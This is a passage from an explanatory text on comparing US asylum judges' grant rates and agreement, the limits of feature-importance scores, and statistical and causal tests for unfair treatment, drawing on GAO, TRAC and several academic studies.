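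importance of X = Σ pₓ pₓ* × E[(E[Yₓ | Z] − E[Yₓ* | Z])² | X = x]

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different values x and x*. The term in round brackets is the effect of changing the cue from x* to x among cases with the same other features. The score is therefore a weighted average of squared effects. For the two judges with equal caseloads and grant rates of 80% and 20%, it is 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, which matches the score of the model that used only the judge.

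The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same other features, the value of the cue is unrelated to how the case would have turned out under each value. A missing confounder breaks this assumption. In the two-country example, the assumption holds for the year if the data include nationality, and the year's score is then zero. Without nationality, the score is 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, even though the year had no effect on anyone's decision.

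Second, every value of the cue must be possible for every kind of case. A date fails this test if a new statute applies to every hearing after it, because no later case shows what would have happened under the old law. Comparing hearings just before and just after the statute took effect can help if nobody could choose which side their hearing fell on. Raskutti and colleagues' result on random assignment has a similar limit, since it covers only values that the assignment could have produced.

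Because the formula squares the effects, opposite effects do not cancel. If a policy raises the grant rate by 20 points for half the claimants and lowers it by 20 points for the rest, its average effect is zero, but its importance is 0.02 when half the cases fall under the policy. The positive score correctly reflects that the policy affects decisions.

Finally, the other features should describe the case as it stood before the cue could affect it. A judge may influence the outcome largely by finding a claimant credible or not, which makes the credibility finding a mediator. If the model includes that finding as a feature, the judge's importance score misses most of the judge's influence, even if the court assigns cases at random. An analyst who wants the judge's full effect has to use only what was in the file when the court assigned the case, which excludes the credibility finding and everything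 else the judge wrote.

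## Differences between judges

The judge is one of the few features of a case that some courts assign at random. If one judge in such a court grants far more claims than another, differences between their claimants don't explain the gap, so the judge influences the outcome. Importance scores measure this influence poorly. The judge's ID had an importance of only 0.7% in the American random forest and added almost no accuracy to the Canadian one, although judges' grant rates differed widely in both countries. Researchers who want to know how much the outcome depends on the judge therefore compare judges directly.

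### Disparity and disagreement

A disparity between two judges is a difference in their grant rates. Two judges disagree about a claim if one would grant it and the other would refuse it. Suppose two judges would each grant half of the same 100 claims. They would disagree about none of the claims if they picked the same 50, all of them if they picked opposite halves, and about half of them if they both tossed coins. The disparity is zero in each case. A model trained on their decisions would give the judge no importance, because knowing the judge does not change the chance of a grant.

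Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, argue that well-known studies of US asylum courts measured disparity and drew conclusions about disagreement. Grant rates do set limits on agreement. If one judge would grant a share p of a set of claims and the other a share q, the share A on which they agree satisfies

|p + q − 1| ≤ A ≤ 1 − |p − q|

If one judge grants 80% of claims and another grants 20%, they can agree on at most 40% of claims, because the 60-point gap means they must disagree on at least 60%. Two judges who each grant 50% could agree on anywhere from none to all of the claims, while two who each grant 5% must agree on at least 90%, whichever claims they grant. The records cannot narrow these ranges further because only one judge decides each claim.

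### Grant rates within one court

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, made differences between judges a public issue in the United States. They studied decisions from January 2000 to August 2004 and compared judges who sat in the same court and heard claimants of the same nationality. The extremes among judges with at least 50 such cases were far apart:

| Court and claimants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
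|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |

The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims, so luck cannot explain a gap of 72 points.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted outliers, meaning judges whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below their court's average. When cases from all the main refugee-producing countries were combined, 32% of the judges in New York, Miami and Los Angeles were outliers. The cutoffs depend on the court's average. In Miami, where the average was 23%, a judge who granted 38% was an outlier. In New York, where it was 52%, a judge had to grant less than 26% or more than 78%. Among New York's Albanian cases, where the average was 67%, no judge could be a high outlier, because that would require a grant rate above 100%.

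The same problem affects the figures for asylum officers, who consider many claims before a court does. In an office that granted 15% of Chinese claims, about 60% of officers were outliers on those claims, compared with about 7% in an office that granted 72%. Officers in the first office may well have been less consistent, but the measure would exaggerate the difference.

GAO's *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016) treats affirmative and defensive asylum claims separately. People file affirmative claims on their own initiative with an asylum officer, who refers many of the unsuccessful ones to a court. They raise defensive claims in court to avoid removal from the country. From May 2007 to September 2014, judges' grant rates for affirmative claims ranged from 23% to 83% in New York, from 5% to 39% in San Francisco, from 0% to 31% in Los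 Angeles and from 0% to 17% in Miami.

GAO then used a statistical model to hold constant the claimant's nationality, language, lawyer and dependants, the judge's gender and experience, and several other features. For an average affirmative claimant, the estimated chance of asylum was 13% before a strict judge and 60% before a lenient one, a difference of 47 percentage points. For a defensive claimant, it was 11% and 68%, a difference of 57 points.

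These ranges cover the middle 95% of judges, so each describes the gap between two unusual judges. If judges' tendencies follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, as the model assumes, the 47-point range implies that two judges picked at random would differ by about 14 points on average.

TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) gives grant rates for judges with at least 100 decisions in fiscal years 2012 to 2017. Rates ranged from 3% to 91% in San Francisco, from 1% to 89% in Newark, from 3% to 71% in Los Angeles and from 42% to 97% in New York. Some courts were much more uniform. In Honolulu, for example, the two judges' rates differed by 6 percentage points. For the six years to August 2025, TRAC again found the widest gap in San Francisco, where rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%.

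Chance always accounts for some of the gap between the highest and lowest judges' grant rates. If 35 judges had the same true grant rate of 50% and each decided 100 claims, their highest and lowest recorded rates would typically differ by about 20 percentage points. That is far less than the gaps in the large courts, but enough to explain some of the smaller gaps.

The highest grant rate among Los Angeles judges is 31% in one set of figures and 71% in the other. The two sets differ in the periods and kinds of claim they cover, and in how the rate was calculated. GAO divided grants by all completed applications, including those that claimants withdrew or abandoned and those that the court closed without a ruling. TRAC divided grants by grants and denials only. Excluding cases without a ruling can more than double a judge's rate.

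### Random assignment and its exceptions

TRAC's *Asylum Decisions Vary Widely Across Judges and Courts* concludes that differences between judges in the same court cannot come from the worthiness of the cases, because random assignment gives those judges similar caseloads. The gap between two judges' rates then estimates how much the rate would change if the court moved a whole caseload from one to the other. The gap is also the minimum share of claims on which the two would disagree. If Newark had assigned cases perfectly at random, its strictest and most lenient judges would have disagreed on at least 88% of claims.

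The conclusion depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. In a later report, TRAC says its comparison holds if assignment is random, as the agency that runs the courts says it is. According to Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, an automated process assigns most new cases, but administrators can correct imbalances by hand or spare a judge with a heavy caseload. Cases that return to the court usually go back to the judge who had them first, and in some courts a particular judge hears the cases of unaccompanied children. The agency told them that such special assignments made up a low single-digit percentage of cases, too few to explain the gaps in the largest courts.

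Specialised dockets can affect an individual judge's denial rate much more. TRAC's figures include a judge who denied 9% of 665 claims in New York's main court and 70% of 122 claims in its court for detained people. The second figure alone would make the judge look strict. Courts have created new dockets since 2004, such as the Dedicated Docket that TRAC examined in *Quality vs Quantity* (2022), so an assumption of random assignment that held in 2004 needs checking again for later years.

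Judges also serve in different years. Suppose two judges decide exactly alike and both follow the national trend, but one retires before the recent fall in US grant rates and the other starts after it. Their career grant rates would be far apart, even though no claimant could have been assigned by chance to one rather than the other, because they never served at the same time.

Reassignment also complicates comparisons between judges. Of the cases that Auerbach and Sobel studied, 29% had a different judge at the last proceeding than at the first. If the records attribute the outcome to the last judge, that judge may have taken over the case for a reason related to its difficulty. Even if the handover was random, the first judge's rulings may have shaped what followed. Attributing the outcome to the first judge preserves the original random assignment, as in a medical trial that counts patients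 in the group to which they were first assigned even if they later changed treatment.

The judge may affect which claims are filed, because defensive claimants usually learn the judge's name before they apply. If a strict judge's reputation discourages weak claims, that judge decides a stronger set of cases, and the gap in grant rates understates the difference in strictness. Lawyers may also accept or decline a client after learning who the judge is. The lawyer would then be a mediator, and adjusting for the lawyer would remove part of the judge's influence.

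Random assignment of cases shows that the judge matters, but not which of the judge's traits is responsible. In the data from 2000 to 2004, female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges' gender and career history are not randomly assigned, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between the men and women appointed. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report that the association persisted after they adjusted for other features, including judges' earlier work. For 2007 to 2014, GAO found no clear association between a judge's gender and grants of affirmative claims, but women granted defensive claims at 1.4 times the rate men did.

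Random assignment within a court does not make different courts comparable. One judge in TRAC's table granted 33% of claims in Miami and 80% in New York.

### Predicting appeals from the first judge

Chen has also trained random forests to predict the outcome of appeals against US asylum decisions, using the identity of the judge who made the original decision. About 59.5% of the 438,696 appeals in the test failed, so always predicting failure would be 59.5% accurate. The forests achieved the following accuracy:

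| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 67.5% |
| Nationality only | 68.3% |
| Nationality and judge | 70.4% |
| Nationality, judge and year | 74.1% |
| All features | 79.2% |

The table does not support Chen's claim that the accuracy is largely due to the judge. Nationality alone predicts slightly better than the judge alone. Adding the judge to a nationality-only model raises accuracy by 2.1 points, and adding nationality to a judge-only model raises it by 2.9. The two features overlap because judges sit in different courts, which hear different mixes of nationalities.

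The judge's 2.1 points are also hard to interpret, because an appeal can succeed even when the original judge made no mistake. Chen treats a successful appeal against a denial as a sign that the judge made one, and judges who wrongly refuse strong claims should lose more appeals. But Chen's own results include many Haitians who were refused before 2009 and succeeded after the 2010 earthquake, which the original judges could not have taken into account. Judges who served shortly before such events would lose more appeals than others even if their original decisions were equally good.

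### Scores for consistency and partisanship

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) tries to measure disagreement between judges across the whole system. It uses nearly 6 million immigration court proceedings and treats cases as similar if they share a nationality, a court and a five-year period. For each decision, it calculates the share of similar cases before other judges that ended the same way. A judge's cohort consistency is the average of these shares over all the judge's decisions. The mean cohort consistency was 0.79.

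For each decision, their partisanship score is the share of similar cases that ended the opposite way under a different political climate, meaning that a different party held the presidency or the state had voted for a different party. The mean score was 0.18. Models using the two scores explained 58.5% of the variation in decisions. Raman and colleagues concluded that asylum depends mostly on the political climate and the judge, not on the merits of the case.

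That conclusion fails because both scores are calculated using the decision they are supposed to predict. Suppose politics has no effect and claims succeed at the data's overall grant rate of 12.9% under every government. Each successful claim then gets a partisanship score of 0.871, because 87.1% of similar cases ended in refusal, and each unsuccessful claim gets 0.129. The score predicts every outcome, although politics influenced none of them. Its mean would be 2 × 0.129 × 0.871 = 0.22, higher than the 0.18 in the real data.

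The consistency score has a similar problem. If every judge granted a random 12.9% of claims, the probability that two decisions matched would be 0.129² + 0.871² = 0.775. The reported mean of 0.79 is barely higher. This does not show that judges decided at random, but it makes the score very weak evidence of consistency.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leak the decision into the prediction, but argue that the scores also carry information about politics and judges. They report that the model with partisanship alone explained slightly more variation than the models with both scores. The model with consistency alone was 86.98% accurate, compared with 87.13% for always predicting denial. The part of the analysis about individual judges therefore added nothing to the prediction.

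Higher consistency was also associated with lower grant rates, with a correlation of −0.82. Judges in El Paso rarely grant asylum, so they score as highly consistent whether or not they refuse the right people. The average score was 0.77 for female judges and 0.80 for male judges. Because most claims were refused and women granted more claims than men did, one would expect women to score lower even if they applied the law equally well.

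### Judges who could have heard the same case

Auerbach and Sobel designed their study to avoid most of the problems with comparing judges. They used affirmative claims filed between May 2007 and September 2014, because people file these before a court assigns a judge. They selected cases by filing date, since cases that finish in a given period mix old, difficult ones with new, easy ones. They attributed each outcome to the first judge and left out legal representation, which the claimant may have arranged after learning the judge's name.

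For each claim, they then looked for other judges who could have been assigned it. They counted a judge as eligible if the judge held initial scheduling hearings, known as master calendar hearings, in the same court on the same day. They picked one eligible judge at random as the alternate. Of the 102,388 claims in the 16 largest locations, 92,218 had at least one eligible alternate.

Nobody observes how the alternate would have decided, so a model has to estimate it from the alternate's own cases. For each court, Auerbach and Sobel fitted Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up 200 small decision trees and limits each tree's contribution. Its features included nationality, language, family members, the dates of the application and hearing, and the judge's identity, gender and career. The model produces 5,000 plausible versions of the predictions, and their spread shows how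 uncertain the predictions are. Three other models gave similar average results.

The estimate depends on two main assumptions. The first is that, among claims with the same recorded features, the strength of the evidence is unrelated to which judge got the case. The second is that the alternate judge would treat a claim as they treated claims with the same features and evidence in their own caseload.

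For each claim, let p be the estimated chance of asylum before the assigned judge and q the chance before the alternate. The average of p − q shows whether a judge is more generous than eligible colleagues, but differences in opposite directions cancel out. Auerbach and Sobel therefore also average |p − q|, the size of the difference.

This average absolute disparity was 21 points in New York and 5.8 points in West Los Angeles. Of the 20 New York judges with the most cases, six had a disparity above 30 points, and most of the others differed from their colleagues by about 18 points on average. In West Los Angeles, all 20 of the busiest judges were below 10 points. The overall grant rate was 55.8% in New York and 8.8% in West Los Angeles, so typical judges had more room to differ in New York. But Baltimore's disparity was only 4.8 points with a grant rate of 30.8%, so a court can have a small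 disparity without a very low grant rate.

### From grant rates to agreement

To estimate agreement, one also has to know whether two judges would grant the same claims. Auerbach and Sobel start from what would happen if, among claims with identical recorded features, the judges decided independently. They then allow for evidence that the records leave out. If both judges would find the same testimony persuasive, they agree more often than their separate grant rates suggest. The estimate is

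agreement = average of [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] + 2α × Cov(p, q)

Cov(p, q) measures how much the two judges' chances rise and fall together across claims with different recorded features. α sets how much more they move together because of unrecorded evidence. With α = 1, unrecorded evidence contributes as much as all the recorded features do. For any α, the estimate for a claim is capped at the highest value that p and q allow.

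| Assumption | Agreement across 16 courts |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 62.7% |
| Independent decisions given the recorded features | 73% |
| α = 1 | 78.2% |
| α = 2 | 82.7% |
| α = 3 | 85.9% |
| Highest possible | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel consider α = 1 more than reasonable, because the merits of a claim ought to influence any judge and the records contain nothing about them. They compare the resulting 78.2% to a panel of eight judges in which seven would decide the same way. Two judges drawn at random from that panel agree 75% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel conclude that the sweeping criticism of US immigration judges as partial and unprofessional is largely unsubstantiated.

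Their study shows that two typical judges differ less than the two most extreme ones. The highest possible agreement of 88.4% implies an average absolute disparity of 11.6 points across the 16 courts, close to the 14 points that GAO's model implies for two randomly chosen judges. The older and newer studies therefore differ mainly in which number they emphasise.

The same figures also show that the judge mattered. Even at the upper bound, a different eligible judge would have changed the outcome of more than one claim in ten, and at 78.2% agreement, more than one in five. The panel of eight is only one pattern that fits the estimate, which cannot show whether judges disagreed a little about every claimant or a great deal about some. Two judges would also agree 78% of the time if all judges agreed on 56% of claims and decided the other 44% as if by coin toss.

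### Three reasons for caution about 78.2%

The value of α is a judgment call that no amount of data on single decisions can test. Setting α at zero or higher assumes that evidence which makes one judge more willing to grant asylum never makes another less willing. That is plausible for a medical report but less certain for testimony, since one judge may take a very detailed story as a sign of truth and another as a sign of rehearsal. If judges often read evidence in opposite ways, agreement could be below 73%, though not below 62.7% if the estimated grant rates are right.

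Many of the claims that count towards agreement never received a ruling. Judges granted 29.6% of claims and denied 10.3%. Claimants withdrew or abandoned 23.9%, and the remaining 36.2% ended in other ways, such as administrative closure. Auerbach and Sobel count all claims without a ruling as not granted, which is reasonable because the assigned judge might affect whether a claimant gives up. But if 60 of 100 claims would end without a ruling whichever judge was assigned, and two judges agree on half of the other 40, their agreement is 80% across all claims but only 50%, no better than a coin toss, on the claims they decide.

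Agreement is also almost automatically high where nearly all claims fail. Atlanta granted 1.7% of claims and Omaha 2.9%. In these and the other courts with the lowest grant rates, the lower bounds on agreement were above 80%. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares actual agreement with the agreement expected if two people decided independently at their usual rates. Two judges who each grant 5% of claims would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Auerbach and Sobel reject kappa for courts because two judges who look at the same claim will respond to some of the same facts, so chance is not a natural standard. That is a fair objection to using kappa to grade judges, but 92% is still only 1.5 percentage points above the agreement expected by chance.

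However, grant rates do not explain all the variation in agreement. Washington and Chicago granted similar shares of claims, 33.7% and 29.9%. If judges decided independently given the recorded features, agreement would be 78% in Washington and 63% in Chicago. With α = 1, agreement would be about 95% and 68%. The recorded features separate likely grants from likely refusals much better in Washington, and judges there respond to them in similar ways. This pattern is better evidence of consistency than the high agreement in Atlanta.

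Comparing judges with their colleagues cannot detect an error that they all make. The Charlotte court granted about 0.1% of 1,329 claims, so its judges agreed on almost every claim, even if some of the people they refused had a right to asylum. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge this limit of what they call a community standard. Under a gold standard, every judge decides the same model cases, for which experts have already settled the right answers. This could reveal shared errors, but judges may behave differently in a test than in court.

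### What officials have done with judges' statistics

An unusual grant rate does not show that a judge has misapplied the law. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with a very high rate might be deciding fairly while stricter judges lower the average. They oppose disciplining judges on the basis of grant rates alone and recommend training, a more independent appeal body and closer study of the outliers. Judges in six courts told GAO that the law leaves room for different decisions. For example, when testimony is credible and detailed, one judge may lawfully require further evidence while another accepts the testimony alone.

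The US government has used such figures mainly to decide on training and supervision. TRAC published its first report on differences between judges in July 2006. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, ordered the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, to examine the findings. According to TRAC, the agency confirmed there was a problem and introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC found in 2009 that the differences had decreased somewhat, but by 2016 they had grown again in 12 of the 16 courts it studied. By then the backlog had risen and the agency was concentrating on speed. The timing is consistent with training having helped for a while, but other changes in the courts could also explain it.

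In 2008, GAO recommended that the agency identify judges who might benefit from extra help. The agency instead trained all judges and compared their grant rates before and after. This comparison would show whether the rates moved closer together, but not whether more decisions were right.

Raman and colleagues propose looking for outliers among groups of judges with low cohort consistency, so that the Justice Department can give them more training and supervision. Because low consistency goes with high grant rates, this would mostly single out judges who grant asylum often. Those judges could raise their scores by refusing more people. If every judge granted exactly 5.5% of the same claims, which was the national grant rate in June 2026, any two of them would agree on at least 89% of the claims, even if they chose the successful claimants at random.

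## What it takes to show unfair treatment

Unfair treatment is a worse outcome or procedure that no legitimate reason justifies. It can occur even when judges agree, and disagreement between them is not enough to prove it. There are several kinds of unfair treatment, and each must be proved separately.

### Treatment, impact and procedure

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a trait such as race, religion or sex. Under US constitutional law, a claimant must show that a government official acted with a discriminatory purpose (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*). The usual statistical evidence is a regression, a model that estimates whether group membership still predicts the decision among people who are alike in other recorded respects. Courts typically also want evidence of motive, such as an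 official's own words.

Proving disparate impact requires showing that a rule or practice puts a group at a disadvantage and that it lacks adequate justification, whatever the motive behind it. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job.

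In the United States, disparate impact claims depend on particular statutes, such as those on employment and housing, and the federal government has recently cut back their use. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Justice Department removed such liability from its rules for federally funded programmes in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Education did the same in July 2026, arguing that the rules let demographic data alone establish a violation. Under the doctrine as Jung and colleagues describe it, a disparity must also be unjustified. An auditor can apply that definition even where the law does not allow anyone to sue under it.

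Procedural unfairness concerns how a judge reaches a decision. For Barale and colleagues, procedural fairness includes whether a tribunal applies its process consistently and whether its reasons align across cases. The proof is usually in the individual file, which might show that the interpreter made serious errors or that the judge relied on a document the claimant never saw. The claimant doesn't have to show that someone else did better, and may have a valid complaint even if the claim would have failed anyway. A decision model can miss this kind of unfairness completely. If a tribunal gives every claimant the same poor interpretation, a feature recording interpretation quality has the same value in every case, so it cannot help predict the outcome.

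### From an important trait to an unfair decision

People who read an importance ranking as evidence of unfair treatment rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The trait is important in the decision model.
2. The trait influences the decisions.
3. Its influence leaves members of the group worse off.
4. No legitimate reason justifies the difference.

The ranking supports only the first premise. The second needs causal evidence, and the third needs the direction of the effect. The fourth needs a legal or ethical standard for which reasons are legitimate.

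Nationality can satisfy the first three premises and fail the fourth. People from a peaceful country may do worse than people from a country at war because of where they come from, but the law requires judges to consider the difference in danger. Officials in most other settings are supposed to ignore race, religion and nationality, but in asylum cases, as Barale and colleagues point out, these traits are part of the legal grounds for protection. A tribunal whose decisions had no relation to nationality would probably be neglecting conditions in the countries that people flee. Judges can still use nationality unfairly, for instance by distrusting everyone from one country, but its importance score would be high whether they used it fairly or unfairly.

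### A severe disadvantage for a small group

The argument also fails in the other direction, because a trait can have very low importance although the group suffers badly. Take 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) come from members of a minority. Judges grant 10% of these claims, but 30% of equally strong claims from everyone else. The overall grant rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 30% = 29.6%, and the variance of the outcomes is 0.296 × 0.704 = 0.208. Membership of the minority accounts for

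0.02 × 0.98 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.00078

of that variance, or about 0.4%.

Now suppose that the grant rate was 10 percentage points higher in the first half of the period than in the second, and that each half contains the same number of claims. The period accounts for

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.0025

of the variance, or about 1.2%. This is three times as much as minority membership, although the gap between the two periods is only half as large. A ranking would place the date well above the minority. Yet the change over time might have a good explanation, such as a peace agreement, while the example leaves no good explanation for the minority's low grant rate. With equal treatment, about 60 of its members would have received asylum, and only 20 did.

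Comparing grant rates is enough to reveal the gap. If each of the 200 claims had a 30% chance of being granted, the number of grants would typically fall within about 6.5 of 60, so chance alone would almost never produce a result as low as 20. In practice, it is hard to establish that the claims were equally strong.

### A trait that scores zero

A group's trait can even have no importance if another feature carries the same information. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the former practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan in each of two neighbourhoods and their finances are equally good. In the first neighbourhood, 90 applicants are Black and 10 are white, and in the second, 10 are Black and 90 are white. The lender refuses everyone in the first neighbourhood and approves 60% of the applicants of each race in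 the second. It therefore approves 6 of the 100 Black applicants and 54 of the 100 white ones.

If a model includes the neighbourhood, race adds nothing to its predictions, so the leave-one-out importance of race is zero. A regression that adjusts for neighbourhood would also show no discrimination, even if the lender chose the neighbourhood to exclude Black applicants.

In an asylum dataset, a claimant's language or home province could act as a proxy for ethnicity, so removing the ethnicity column would not solve the problem. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) warns that programs that learn from past asylum decisions can pick up a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected trait. An auditor therefore has to check how well the other columns predict group membership, and compare outcomes with and without adjusting for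 them.

### Which differences to adjust for

Jung and colleagues describe two opposite errors in choosing what to adjust for. Omitted-variable bias arises when the analysis leaves out a legitimate reason for the decision that is more common in one group. If loan officers consider payment history and the data lack it, the analysis may find discrimination where there is none. Included-variable bias arises when the analysis adjusts for something that is itself part of the unfairness. In *Griggs*, comparing only employees with the same education would have made the racial gap smaller, because the diploma rule itself kept Black employees from promotion.

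The credibility finding in an asylum case can lead to either error. Suppose a tribunal's judges believe 60% of the claimants in group A and 30% of those in group B. In both groups, they grant 80% of the claims they believe and none of the others. Group A's grant rate is therefore 48% and group B's is 24%, but there is no gap among claimants with the same credibility finding.

If group B really gave weaker testimony, leaving out credibility would show a 24-point bias that doesn't exist. If its testimony was just as good and the judges were quicker to disbelieve it, adjusting for credibility would hide a real 24-point bias. The tribunal's records would look the same in both situations, so telling them apart requires an assessment of the testimony that does not come from the judges under audit.

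Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression as a way to avoid both errors when decisions have a clear and measurable purpose. They tested it on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. Jung and colleagues first used all the recorded information, including race, to estimate the chance that a frisk would find one. They then compared how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated chance. A feature such as "furtive movements" could justify a frisk only as far as it helped to predict a weapon. They also calculated how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

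Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk, meaning the chance of being frisked divided by the chance of not being frisked, were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Adjusting for every recorded feature reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting only for the estimated chance of a weapon raised it to about 2, partly because the white pedestrians stopped were more likely to have a weapon. The disparities would remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon.

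The disparity therefore looks slight or large depending on what the analysis adjusts for. The larger figure measures disparate impact and does not show what officers intended. In a simulation where frisks did not depend directly on race, the method still found that minorities' odds of being frisked were 1.6 to 1.7 times as high, because the simulated officers relied on features that were more common among minorities but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

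### Outcome tests and marginal cases

Another approach is to examine how the decisions turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed such an outcome test for lending. If a bank lends to members of a minority only when they are exceptionally reliable, those borrowers should repay their loans more often than others do. A higher repayment rate would suggest that the bank applies a stricter standard to the minority.

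The test can indicate a double standard where there is none. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups. Its white borrowers will repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, so the test wrongly suggests that the bank is stricter with Black applicants.

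Comparing repayment rates can also miss a double standard. Suppose half the white applicants have a 99% chance of repaying and half have a 91% chance, and the bank lends to all of them because it requires only 90%. Black applicants have either a 95% or a 92% chance, but the bank requires 94% from them. Both groups of borrowers repay 95% of the time, yet the bank refuses Black applicants with a 92% chance of repaying while it lends to white applicants with a 91% chance.

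In both examples, the average over all borrowers hides what happens near the cutoff. A valid test would compare marginal cases, the people in each group whom the bank narrowly accepted, but bank records rarely identify them. A later method, the threshold test, estimates each group's cutoff with a statistical model, but Jung and colleagues note that its results depend partly on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

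In asylum cases, even the outcome is unknown. If a state deports someone after a refusal, it may never learn whether that person came to harm. Safety after return would not prove the refusal right, because the legal test is about the risk a person faces, and many people who face a serious risk escape harm. People who receive asylum stay, so nobody finds out what would have happened to them at home. Risk-adjusted regression fails too, because it needs some cases with a known outcome to estimate the risk in the others.

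Verfassungsblog describes the general problem as the lack of a "ground truth" against which to compare decisions. Appeal rulings cannot serve as one because they are also judges' decisions.

### Fairness metrics that treat past decisions as correct

Fairness metrics compare a program's predictions across groups. Several suit programs that predict an event people can later check, such as a loan default. A decision model instead predicts the judge's own decision, which changes what the metrics mean.

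Barale and colleagues, for instance, apply a metric called equal opportunity to their models of Canadian decisions. A model satisfies this metric if it correctly identifies the same share of successful cases in each group. In their data, a successful case is one that a judge granted, so the metric leaves out anyone a judge wrongly refused.

A model that copies bias can pass a fairness metric that a model correcting the bias fails. In the minority of 200 claimants, judges granted 20 claims and refused another 40 that were just as strong as claims they granted to other people. A model that reproduces every decision finds all the grants in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. A second model makes the same predictions for the majority but predicts a grant for all 60 strong minority claims. It also finds every grant, but under equalised odds, a stricter metric, the extra 40 count as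 false alarms. Its false alarm rate is 40 ÷ 180 = 22% for the minority and zero for the majority, so it fails equalised odds, while the first model passes because it has no false alarms in either group.

| Metric | What it requires | Takes past decisions as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same share of predicted grants in each group | no |
| Equal opportunity | The model finds the same share of each group's actual grants | yes |
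| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and the same false alarm rate among actual refusals | yes |
| Calibration | Cases with the same prediction have the same actual grant rate in each group | yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same prediction if the person had belonged to another group | no |

A model that gave each member of the minority a 10% chance of asylum would also be calibrated, because judges granted 10% of their claims.

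A demographic parity test would detect the minority's low grant rate, but a table of grant rates already shows it without a model. The test would also count any difference in grant rates between nationalities as unfair, including differences that the law requires.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the metric of the same name, the last in the table, because past decisions may be biased. To apply it, an analyst needs a causal model of what else would be different if a person belonged to another group. Raskutti and colleagues treat each fairness metric as a different sense in which the trait is irrelevant. Demographic parity requires that the trait have no association with the prediction, while counterfactual fairness requires that it have no causal effect. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether discrimination should be defined as such an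 effect.

### The dispute over causal definitions

Under the causal definition in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others because of her race. Some courts have reasoned similarly. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a US employment case discussed in a Phenomenal World article (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. Audit studies apply this idea, for example by sending employers similar job applications under names that suggest different races.

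Nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest of their life as it was. Researchers therefore usually study the effect of perceived race. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, use the example of a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. One can imagine changing only the word that states the person's race. Let Y(b) be the prosecutor's decision if the report says "Black" and Y(w) the decision if it says "white", with 1 for a charge and 0 for none. The effect they want to measure is

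E[Y(b) − Y(w) | arrested]

This is the average difference in charging among people whom the police arrested. An analyst can estimate it from records under two conditions. First, among arrested people with the same recorded features, the race in the report must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. Second, each such group must include both Black and white people. The analyst can then compare charging rates within each group and average the differences.

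The police may have discriminated earlier, when they made the arrest or wrote the report that the prosecutor read. Gaebler and colleagues show that this need not distort the estimate, provided the analyst has everything that influenced the prosecutor. In their simulations, leaving out the police report led them to underestimate discrimination.

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Prosecutors charged men at a rate 2.5 points higher than similar women. The researchers acknowledge that their data lacked some of the evidence prosecutors saw, such as forensic results. They also stress that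 the estimate covers only the prosecutors' own contribution. If heavier policing gave Black people longer criminal records, the estimate does not count that effect.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the causal definition itself. On her view, race is a social status that slavery, segregation and other institutions created, not just skin colour or ancestry, and it affects how people interpret everything else about a person. Changing only the signs of race therefore doesn't isolate race. She also regards discrimination as a thick ethical concept, which means that, like "cruel", it both describes and evaluates an act. Calling an act discriminatory requires an account of what the category means in society and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated.

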